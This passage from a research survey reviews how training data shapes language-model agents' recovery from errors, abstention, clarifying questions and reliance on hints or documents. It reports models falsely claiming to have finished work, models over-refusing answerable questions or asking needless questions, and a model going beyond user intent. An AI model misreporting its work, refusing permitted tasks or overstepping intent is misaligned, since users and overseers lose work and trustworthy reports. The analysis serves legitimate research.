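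The comparison includes agents trained only on successful ToolBench demonstrations, which is close to clean training. The table gives the recovery rate, which is the share of tool failures the agent recovered from.

| Model | Before training | Successful demonstrations | PALADIN without stored remedies | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
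| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on successful demonstrations raised the recovery rate in three of the four models and lowered it by about 4 points in the fourth, Qwen. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean SFT left a small model almost unable to recover from a tool error. One possible reason for the difference is that successful demonstrations can contain errors. *SWE-Lego* observes that expert demonstrations often include failed calls that the expert later corrects. If some of ToolBench's demonstrations did too, the agents may have learned from them how to recover.

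Practice with failures helped three of the models a lot, even without the stored remedies. For Llama, it was no better than training on successes, and the whole advantage came from looking up the remedy. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, following guidelines that specified the expected recovery strategies. Agents may therefore have scored higher partly because they recovered in GPT-5's style.

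### Mistakes that stay hidden

Unlike a broken tool, which is often obvious, many of an agent's own mistakes go unnoticed at first. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed attempts by six agents at long tasks in desktop applications. They traced each failure to its original mistake, such as misreading a quantity and then using it in an order. The mistake became evident a median of 17 steps later.

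They then restarted agents from their own failed attempts, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them anything was wrong. Even the best agent, GPT 5.5, completed at most 25.5% of these tasks when given three tries at each. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its own mistakes. Smaller models have similar trouble in shorter tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps in two tests of tool use.

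Hu and colleagues' training experiment has the best control group of the recovery studies. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on recoveries from real failures and another on the same amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks. To produce the recoveries, they gave a model hints about the mistake, kept only the attempts that completed the task, and removed the hints before training.

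| Version | Noticed its inherited mistake | Completed tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Trained on successes | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained on recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Training on successes didn't make the model worse at noticing mistakes, so this result doesn't support the idea that clean training destroys an existing ability to recover. It suggests that clean demonstrations teach much less about recovery than demonstrations of recovery do, even with the same tasks and amount of data.

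Noticing a mistake was rarely enough to repair it. Across the six original agents, attempts that recognised the mistake succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for those that didn't. The recovery-trained model completed only 4.7% of the tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake, up from 1.2% before training, and none when it took over 20 or more steps later.

### From one's own mistakes to someone else's instructions

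Some of what the recovery-trained model learned carried over to other agents' mistakes. When it took over right after Kimi-K3 made a mistake, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. But Hu and colleagues presented Kimi-K3's actions to the model as its own history, so it was repairing what appeared to be its own work, made up of actions that nobody had told it to take.

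None of these studies tests whether learning to recover from its own mistakes helps an agent reject someone else's bad instruction. There is reason to expect some benefit, because both tasks require the agent to notice that something doesn't fit, abandon its current plan and find another way to the goal. An agent that has practised turning back from wrong pages should cope better when following a manual leads it to one.

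But a bad manual is a more persistent problem than a slip, because the same wrong instruction is still in the prompt after the agent recovers. The agent has to stop trusting that part of the manual as well as undo the damage. It may also recognise bad advice and follow it anyway, as the code models did with wrong diagnoses. And a model's ability to spot an error can depend on whether the error is its own or someone else's, as with the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, so training that improves correction of one kind need not improve correction of the other.

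Recovery training could even make an agent more obedient. In these experiments, the agent makes a mistake or a tool fails, while the task instructions remain correct. Each successful correction therefore returns the agent to following its instructions, and no example rewards it for doubting them. Lv and colleagues' PAFT comes closer to teaching doubt, since in some of its examples an agent changes its approach after a tool stops working as described, but it doesn't include a false plan either.

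A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on clean demonstrations and another on recoveries from its own mistakes, using only correct manuals for both. Each copy would then be tested with correct manuals, flawed manuals and no manual. If recovery training teaches an agent only to repair mistakes, it should help when the agent discovers the flaw by acting on the instruction, such as by reaching a closed road. It should help much less when the agent has to doubt the instruction before acting, especially if the action can't be undone.

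## Task statements with missing information

An agent that recovers well can still finish a task with a bad manual, because the goal is clear and some route leads to it. Recovery doesn't help when the task itself is missing information, such as when a user asks for an alarm without giving a time. The agent can ask for the time, set the alarm for a likely time and tell the user that it guessed, or decline. Asking is usually best when someone is there to answer. Guessing and telling the user works when a wrong guess is easy to undo, and declining makes sense when neither of the other options does.

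If every training task can be solved as stated, none of these responses earns a reward that answering would not. In two studies, such training made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Clean training in these studies therefore lowered scores on flawed tasks in absolute terms, not just relative to scores on good ones.

### Making answerable problems unanswerable

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers.

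The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the problems so that they no longer had an answer. It could do this in five ways:

- **Delete a necessary fact.** Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of her race and double the amount for each further kilometre, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
- **Make a fact vague.** Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
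- **Add an impossible condition.** A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- **Ask about something absent.** Three people share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has.
- **Delete the question.** A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?"

The researchers instructed o3-mini to avoid words such as "unknown" that would give the change away, and let it skip problems it couldn't alter naturally. Two of them checked a sample of 300 changes and judged 87% correct. If some of the other 13% were still solvable, the training rewarded models for declining problems they could have solved.

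In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1. Without that fact, a model trained by ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on unanswerable problems identified the starting number and the count as unknown and declined to answer.

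### Why guessing beats declining

Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

Let *q* be the model's chance of answering correctly if the problem has an answer. When every training problem has one, answering gets an average reward of *q* and declining gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher average reward than declining. RL therefore makes the model decline less often on all problems, including those it has almost no idea how to solve.

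Now suppose that, judging by what the model can see, the problem is unanswerable with probability *u*. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*q* on average and declining earns *u*, so declining is better when

*u* > *q*/(1 + *q*).

*u* has to exceed one third for a problem that the model would solve half the time, but only about 9% for one that it would solve a tenth of the time. This reward therefore also favours declining hard problems that are probably solvable.

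The argument assumes that wrong answers carry no penalty. If each one lost *w* points, declining would be better whenever *q* was below *w*/(1 + *w*), even if every problem had an answer. Such a penalty could preserve the habit of declining during clean training, but the model would practise it only on problems that were too hard, not on problems with a missing fact.

The reward also gives no credit for an answer that relies on a stated assumption. A model would get no reward for replying that Suzanne's parents would give $310 if the race were 5 kilometres long, although many users would prefer that reply to "I don't know".

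SFT can have the same effect without any reward, as it did in the OpenAgent experiment, where the refusal rate fell almost to zero.

### Refusal rates before and after training

Song and colleagues measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems from a collection called UMWP, 246 competition problems they had altered, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. People had labelled or checked the questions in all three sets.

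Ordinary RL lowered the refusal rate of every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on the word problems. The models' average refusal rates were already low at the start of training, between 0% and about 20%. The researchers' main figure, a reduction of more than 80%, is relative to those starting rates, so the drop in percentage points was much smaller.

They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. The table gives the refusal rate after ordinary RL, then after RL on the mixed data.

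| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Both versions of each model trained for the same number of steps, so the content of the data explains the difference. The three larger models ended up declining far more often than they had before any RL.

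The results on factual questions are striking because all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Ruling this out would have required testing answerable factual questions too. In mathematics, the models still solved most of the problems they had solved before, so they were not declining everything.

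Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems usually changed by no more than 5 points. The largest losses, of 3 to 10 points, were on a set of 40 competition problems that each model attempted eight times. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points, but it had barely learned to decline, so extra refusals probably don't explain its loss. The loss may be due to chance, since 10 points on such a small test is equivalent to only four problems.

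That model failed to learn because too few of its training problems were unanswerable. When 30% were, its average refusal rate rose to about 90%, and its accuracy on solvable problems held up. A high share of unanswerable problems made some of the other models less accurate. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

The small model may have needed more examples because RL can only reinforce responses that a model sometimes produces. In the 10% mixture, about 100 of the 1,024 attempts in each training step were at unanswerable problems. A model that declined to answer in one of every thousand such attempts would be rewarded for declining about once every ten steps, or 20 times in the whole run. Tripling the share of unanswerable problems would triple its chances to earn that reward.

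### The price of learning to decline

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) found a greater drawback to learning to decline. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by SFT on 4,600 examples, some of which showed a model declining and explaining what was missing. They then trained it by RL on problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The model received a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It received a 1-point penalty for declining an answerable problem.

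The test covers mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and several other subjects. The second row of the table is for a copy of the model trained without unanswerable questions.

| Training | Answerable questions: correct | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Answerable questions only | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
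| Both kinds, no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Both kinds, with the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does relative to the original model. But the model trained with their method was about 10 points less accurate on these questions than a copy trained only on answerable questions, and it declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. The comparison with that copy is the relevant one for a developer choosing what to put in the training data.

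Without the penalty, a model with a 50% chance of solving an answerable problem should decline once the problem is more than one-third likely to be unanswerable. The penalty raises that threshold to 60%, assuming the model can also explain what is missing.

Much of the ability to decline unanswerable questions was present before training. Adding five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, to the original model's prompt raised its refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% and hardly changed its accuracy on answerable ones. So a model that can detect unanswerable questions can still have a low refusal rate if nothing in the prompt indicates that they may appear.

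An agent that has learned to decline impossible tasks might also give up on a possible task when its manual is flawed. Lv and colleagues' PAFT results suggest that one model can learn both to persist and to decline, but neither Song and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues gave their models a flawed manual.

### Getting agents to ask

"I don't know" is often a poor reply when an agent could get the answer by asking its user one question. To study what real instructions leave out, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 online tools. Of the faulty instructions, 56% lacked a necessary detail, 17% contained an error, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could refer to more than one thing. For example, a request for the director of *The Matrix* is ambiguous if several versions of the film exist.

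Their remedy is a prompt and requires no training. It tells the model to check before each tool call whether the instruction contains everything the tool needs, and to ask the user if it doesn't. They tested the prompt on 200 instructions they had deliberately made faulty. When a detail was missing, the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o asked the right question from 52% to 90%, but its correct final answers rose only from 34% to 36%. For o3-mini, right questions rose from 0% to 78% and correct final answers from 16% to 52%.

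Without the prompt, o3-mini never asked the right question about any kind of fault, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, almost never did. This fits the hallucination tax, because developers train reasoning models heavily by RL on problems with definite answers. But the evidence is weak, because these models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

The case for asking can be written in the same terms as the case for declining. If a question raises the chance of a correct answer from *q* to *q*′ and costs *c* in time and annoyance, it is worth asking when

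*q*′ − *q* > *c*.

When a task already contains everything the agent needs, the reply to a question adds nothing, so the left side is zero. Clean training therefore never rewards asking questions, and it discourages asking if questions carry any penalty.

Training on ambiguous tasks with a user who can answer may still not be enough to teach a model to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. For example, one question was about the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. After SFT on about 1,300 example conversations in which the model asks for clarification, the model never asked anything in the test. They then applied RL with up to two extra rewards.

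One extra reward measures how useful a question was. A frozen copy of the model scores the correct answer *y*\* with and without the user's reply, and the reward is proportional to

log *P*(*y*\* | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(*y*\* | conversation without it).

Asking which year the user means scores well, because the reply makes the right figure much more probable. Asking for "more context" may only get the original question restated. The other extra reward gives the model 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and takes away 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking when the question was clear.

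| Rewards in RL | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Answers and usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Answers and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model in the first row seldom asked questions, although it could have earned more reward by asking, since the simulated user would have told it what it needed. It rarely asked at the start of training, so RL had few successful questions to reinforce, much as the small model hardly learned to decline because it rarely declined at first. Each setting had only one training run, but the differences between the rows are large.

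Other methods also start from complete tasks and create the need to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes splitting a full task description into details, removing some of them and rewarding the model for questions that recover the most useful ones. The method needs no records of real conversations, so developers could apply it to almost any collection of complete tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a measure similar to Li, Wu and Meng's to agents that use tools, which may make mistakes they can't undo if they act too early. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a language model judges the quality of each question. RL with these judgements gave a success rate 80% higher than the original model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4.0's.

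### Needless questions

Li, Wu and Meng's best model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. About 16% of the questions in their data are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would therefore ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 220 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. That share would be even higher for an assistant whose users nearly always write clear instructions.

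The model asked for clarification less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not seen in training, doing so 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

Too many questions can also lower accuracy. Before any training, the same Qwen model scored 0.312 on the financial questions when it answered immediately, and 0.177 when its prompt made it always ask a question first. Prompts that encourage questions can also lead to irrelevant or repeated ones. In one of Wang, Shi and colleagues' set-ups, Gemini 1.5 asked an average of 5.3 such questions for each instruction with a missing detail, whereas GPT-4 asked about 0.5.

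A test that contains only incomplete tasks can't show whether agents ask needless questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a newer test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking too many questions and for failing to seek help when they need it.

Researchers have also begun to train agents to ask fewer and better questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent could question a simulated user before starting a software task. The researchers first measured which missing information most affected success and which questions users could answer. A user who reports a bug, for example, may know what went wrong on the screen but not which file is responsible. The researchers then trained a model, CLARITI, by rewarding it for questions that were both useful and answerable. It matched GPT-5's score of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

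### OpenAI's training on impossible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's earlier reasoning models, especially o3, sometimes claimed to have finished work they had not done. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5's reasoning version on some tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as no network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return error codes, or deleted important content from the user's request.

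GPT-5 gave fewer deceptive responses than o3, meaning responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3 on coding tasks with an obstacle, 11% and 61% with broken browsing tools, and 9% and 87% on questions about an image that OpenAI had removed. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, where GPT-5 correctly abstained 53% of the time and o3 44%.

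The three large improvements were on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. As with PAFT, practice with a particular problem seems to have protected the model mainly against that problem. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than this training, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the training. None of the four scores drops when a model gives up on a task it could have done.

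OpenAI's later system cards also reflect the opposite concern. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the deception tests and also measures how often the model requests unnecessary confirmations, a behavior OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists among the new model's strengths that it "asks for less guidance". In coding tests, OpenAI found that the next version, GPT-5.6, had a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. This may be partly because an agent that seldom asks has to guess more often what the user wants, but other changes between the two models could also explain it.

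## Training with correct hints or documents always in the prompt

Instead of training an agent to ask for missing information, developers can put that information in the prompt as a hint, a worked solution or a retrieved document. Training with aid that is always correct, then removing or corrupting it, closely matches the situation Fu and colleagues ask about. In experiments, models that could copy answers from their hints came to depend on them, but models that had already learned much of what their documents contained came to use the documents less.

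### Why developers add hints

RL compares a model's better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a problem that the model always fails. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes several attempts at each problem. Attempt *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, gets an advantage of

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*) / σ,

where *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

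Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures:

1 − *p<sup>G</sup>* − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>,

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With eight attempts and a *p* of 1%, this probability is less than 8%. If a hint raises *p* to 38%, the probability rises to 98%, so the hint turns a useless problem into a useful one.

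Developers can train the model on the prompt with the hint included, or they can use the hint only to find a solution, remove it, and train the model to produce that solution from the original prompt. The first method rewards the model for relying on the hint, so the model may learn only to do that.

### Hints as a shortcut

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. The model first attempts every problem without help. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the prompt includes the opening part of a reference solution on the next pass through the data. The prompt includes more of the solution after further failures and less after a success. RGPO keeps a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem, then trains the model on that attempt with the hint removed from the prompt.

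Phan and colleagues used a simulation to show what can go wrong with constant hints. In it, a simple policy could either reason through a problem step by step or pick one of 100 answers directly. A copy trained by RL with the full solution, including the final answer, always in view scored 1% when the solution was removed, the same as guessing. A copy trained by RL without hints scored 74.2%, and one trained with RGPO scored 99.4%.

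Training with constant hints nearly eliminated an ability the policy had at the start. Its initial probabilities imply that it would have solved about 23% to 63% of the easy problems, depending on their length, but after training it solved 1% of those too. This is an extreme case because the policy was far simpler than a language model and gained nothing from reasoning once it could see the answer.

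Removing the hint before the training update did not prevent the shortcut. When a version of RGPO always used the full solution to find its training examples, the policy solved 71.2% of the hard training problems but only 1% of the hard test problems, apparently because it had memorised answers.

A real model learned a similar shortcut. When its prompts always included full solutions, its training reward rose quickly and its responses shrank to a few tokens, but it did poorly on problems without hints.

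### Correct, absent and shuffled hints

Phan and colleagues then compared a model trained with constant full hints to one trained with RGPO on MM-Math, a set of math problems with images. At test time, each model received a correct worked solution, no solution or a shuffled solution. The prompt with the shuffled solution included an instruction to use the solution only if it was helpful.

| | Full hints throughout training | Hints only after failure |
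|---|---|---|
| Correct hint (*C*) | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| No hint (*N*) | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Shuffled hint (*F*) | 20.4% | 25.5% |
| Loss from flaws (*C* − *F*) | 74.8 points | 68.3 points |
| Shuffled hint compared with none (*F* − *N*) | −13.2 points | −12.9 points |

The model trained with constant hints scored lower than the RGPO model when hints were flawed, and it lost more from the flaws. Phan and colleagues conclude that RGPO makes a model more resistant to corrupted guidance. But shuffled hints lowered both models' scores by about 13 points compared with no hint, so most of RGPO's advantage with shuffled hints was already there without any hint. RGPO may simply have produced a model that solves problems better on its own. Proportionally, the RGPO model was still slightly more resistant, since shuffled hints removed 34% of its unaided score and 39% of the other model's.

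The test does not include the untrained model, so it can't show whether constant hints made the model worse than it was before training. The two methods differ in more than how often they give hints, because RGPO adds supervised training on its successful hinted attempts. A shuffled solution may also be easier to recognise as unreliable than a manual with one wrong step, so the result may not apply to more plausible errors.

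### Measuring reliance on a hint

A hint can suggest a method or do the work. If a model is stuck on an equation containing *x*² − 5*x* + 6, a hint to try factoring leaves it something to do, while a hint that gives the factors (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) completes the step. Xia and colleagues measure the difference with hint reliance. For a problem *q*, a hint *h* and a solution τ, it is

ρ = log π(τ | *q*, *h*) − log π(τ | *q*).

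A value near zero means the model is about as likely to write this solution without the hint as with it. A large positive value means the solution depends heavily on the hint.

Let *ρ<sub>c</sub>* be the average reliance of the correct solutions that the model writes with the hint. Let *p<sub>h</sub>* be its success rate with the hint and *p* its success rate without it. Xia and colleagues show that *ρ<sub>c</sub>* equals log(*p<sub>h</sub>*/*p*) plus a measure of how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. That second term is never negative, so

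*p* ≥ *p<sub>h</sub>* e<sup>−*ρ<sub>c</sub>*</sup>.

If a model solves half of its attempts with a hint and *ρ<sub>c</sub>* is 0.5, it must solve at least 30% without the hint. If *ρ<sub>c</sub>* is 5, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.3%. The formula describes the model at one moment and does not prove that training on low-reliance solutions will improve the model. In practice, the researchers also divide reliance by the length of the solution, so the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

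The HiLL method trains a second model to write hints for problems on which all of the first model's attempts have failed. It rewards hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures, and reduces the reward when the first model relies heavily on them. Reliance climbed steadily during training without this penalty but stayed low with it, and the penalty also led to shorter, more conceptual hints.

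The table gives average scores on mathematics tests without hints.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| RL without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Unlike RGPO, HiLL trains the model on prompts that still contain the hint. Even without the penalty, this worked better than RL without hints, so hints don't have to harm independent performance when the model receives them only on problems it would otherwise fail. However, each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long. Xia and colleagues did not test either model with wrong hints.

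A low-reliance hint can also be inaccurate. In one example, the task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint gave the length as just above 25, but it is exactly 25.

### Moving hints from the prompt into the model

If hints are useful but an agent shouldn't depend on them, developers can train it to act as though it had read them. Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, did this in four steps:

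1. An agent attempted the training tasks without hints.
2. GPT-4o examined each failure and wrote general hints, such as to open a container before putting an object inside.
3. The agent attempted the tasks again with three retrieved hints in its prompt.
4. The researchers kept the successful attempts, removed the hints, and trained the agent on what remained.

Qwen2.5 agents with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were tested in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table gives success rates averaged over two prompt styles.

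| Agent | ALFWorld, 7B | ALFWorld, 14B | WebShop, 7B | WebShop, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no hints | 26.5% | 79.9% | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Untrained, with hints | 71.3% | 82.1% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| Trained on successes without hints | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.0% | 43.0% |
| Trained on successes with hints, then removed | 73.9% | 91.0% | 22.5% | 43.5% |

In ALFWorld, the agents trained on hinted successes did better without hints than the untrained agents did with them. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples, because the smaller agent succeeded far more often with hints. In WebShop, training on hinted successes was hardly better than training on unhinted ones. Each result comes from a single run.

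Hints lowered the smaller agent's success in WebShop from 13.0% to 8.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the hints pushed the agent towards the wrong product attributes or made its searches too narrow. If so, sound general advice can mislead a weak agent that applies it badly.

Removing the hints during training prepares an agent to work without them, but does not necessarily protect it from flawed ones. The researchers did not test how their trained agents would respond to a flawed hint. Advice trained into the model is also harder to update than a manual, which matters if the environment changes.

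Hints can also go into the reasoning that a model is trained on. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) used a tutor model that could see a reference solution. Whenever another model got stuck on a problem, the tutor cut that model's reasoning back to the last useful step and added a hint in the same style. A smaller model trained on the repaired reasoning scored 64.4% on recent AIME competitions, compared with 60.6% after training on unrepaired reasoning. It also learned to write similar hints to itself at difficult points.

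### Relevant and irrelevant documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Searches often return the wrong document. For example, one search for who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital* returned a passage about an actor named Jason who played a different character.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2-13B on questions without passages, another with only the top search result, and a third with an equal mixture of top results, low-ranked results and random passages. All three versions had the same target answers and trained on only 1,000 to about 1,600 examples per dataset.

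The table shows their results as scores out of 100, averaged over three sets of questions. The untrained model had a few worked examples in its prompt but no passages.

| Training | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | Loss from top to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 41.2 | 37.9 | 15.2 |
| No passages | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 12.1 |
| Top results only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 | 15.4 |
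| Mixture | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 12.5 |

Training with only top results raised the score with random passages by about 7 points over the untrained model and left the loss almost unchanged, so it did not make the model more fragile by either measure. But the version trained without passages scored slightly higher with random passages, and its loss was about 3 points smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the questions, and training with good passages slightly weakened the model's resistance to bad ones.

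The mixture raised scores by about 3 points with random passages and did not lower them with top results. The comparison of training data is fair, but top results are not always relevant, so training on them was only approximately clean.

Worked examples in the prompt had a stronger effect. When Yoran and colleagues added top-ranked results to the examples, the untrained model's average score with random passages fell from 37.9 to 28.1. Adding low-ranked results instead lowered it to 33.5, so the quality of the passages in the examples explains only part of the fall. They suggest that examples that use passages lead the model to use irrelevant ones too.

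Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, extended this approach to specialised subjects. They trained models on questions paired with relevant documents and distractors, with answers that quoted the relevant passage. *A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that some RAFT examples contain only distractors, which forces the model to use its own knowledge. RAFT improved results on all three datasets, but those gains reflect the whole method, not just the distractors.

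A distractor is easier to reject than Wang and colleagues' misleading workflows because it is irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to discard irrelevant documents and still rely on a relevant one that is wrong.

### Learning to ignore correct documents

Training with correct documents can also make a model rely on documents less. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradicted their knowledge, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how often the models answered from the passage. During instruction tuning on the TULU dataset, the rate for Llama2-7B rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on ordinary tests kept improving after the fall began.

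The researchers first checked whether the model had simply learned more facts that contradicted the passages. They removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, but the model's reliance on false passages about capitals still fell. Next they trained only on examples that came with a passage or other supporting text, and reliance fell in that test too.

Goyal and colleagues prevented most of the fall in the model's reliance on the text by removing the quarter of training examples whose answers were easiest to predict without it. A model may already know which instrument Einstein played, for example, but it needs the passage to name the instrument of a fictional character called Emmy.

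They attribute the rise and fall to a change in which examples most influence training. At first, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, so these have the most influence and the model learns to read the passage. Once it answers them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from questions like the one about Einstein, where its memory is the stronger clue. The researchers prove that this can happen in a simplified one-layer network, and their filtering experiments support the same explanation in full-sized models.

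Other studies fit this account. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with supporting text rely more on it, and less on stored knowledge, than models trained without it. They compared models trained on different data, whereas Goyal and colleagues found a fall over time within one training run. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common datasets actually depend on the supplied text. Marking those that do with a special token helped models pay more attention to the text when the token appeared.

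A more direct remedy is to add training examples whose documents contradict the model's knowledge and whose target answers follow the documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses such examples to strengthen reliance on retrieved text. Goyal and colleagues found that adding 10% of these examples to one dataset increased reliance on altered biographies, but did not help the model follow instructions to give a famous quotation an unusual ending. It also lowered accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%.

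Training a model to rely more on supplied text can also weaken its other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning a model on tasks that depend on such text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

### When to expect too much or too little reliance

As in the two-action model, whether training encourages a model to use an aid depends on how well the model could do without the aid. But even a correct aid doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the model may misread it or struggle to apply it.

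A model is most likely to rely too much on an aid when the aid is easy to copy and the problem is hard. Both were true of the full solutions in the RGPO test, where the model scored 95.2% with them and 33.6% without. A model is likely to rely too little on an aid when it can already answer without it, as with many of the documents in instruction tuning. Training then does little to reward using the documents and may even reward answering from memory.

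The results from Yoran and colleagues broadly follow this pattern. On a set of questions that require several facts, the model trained with top results scored 66.7 when given them, while the model trained without passages scored 42.2 without them. Random passages reduced the first model's score to 37.5. On yes-or-no questions that rely more on common sense, top results didn't help, and random passages reduced the score only from 69.0 to 66.9. However, a model's score can also fall further when passages help it more, so these results don't show that training caused the difference.

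An agent's reliance on guidance may change in the same way during a long training run. At first, a manual for an unfamiliar website contains information the agent has no other way to know, so training rewards following it closely. Once the agent has memorised the steps, it may start to neglect the manual, as Gu and colleagues' fine-tuned agents did with their documentation.

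## Noisy wording and wrong answers in instruction tuning

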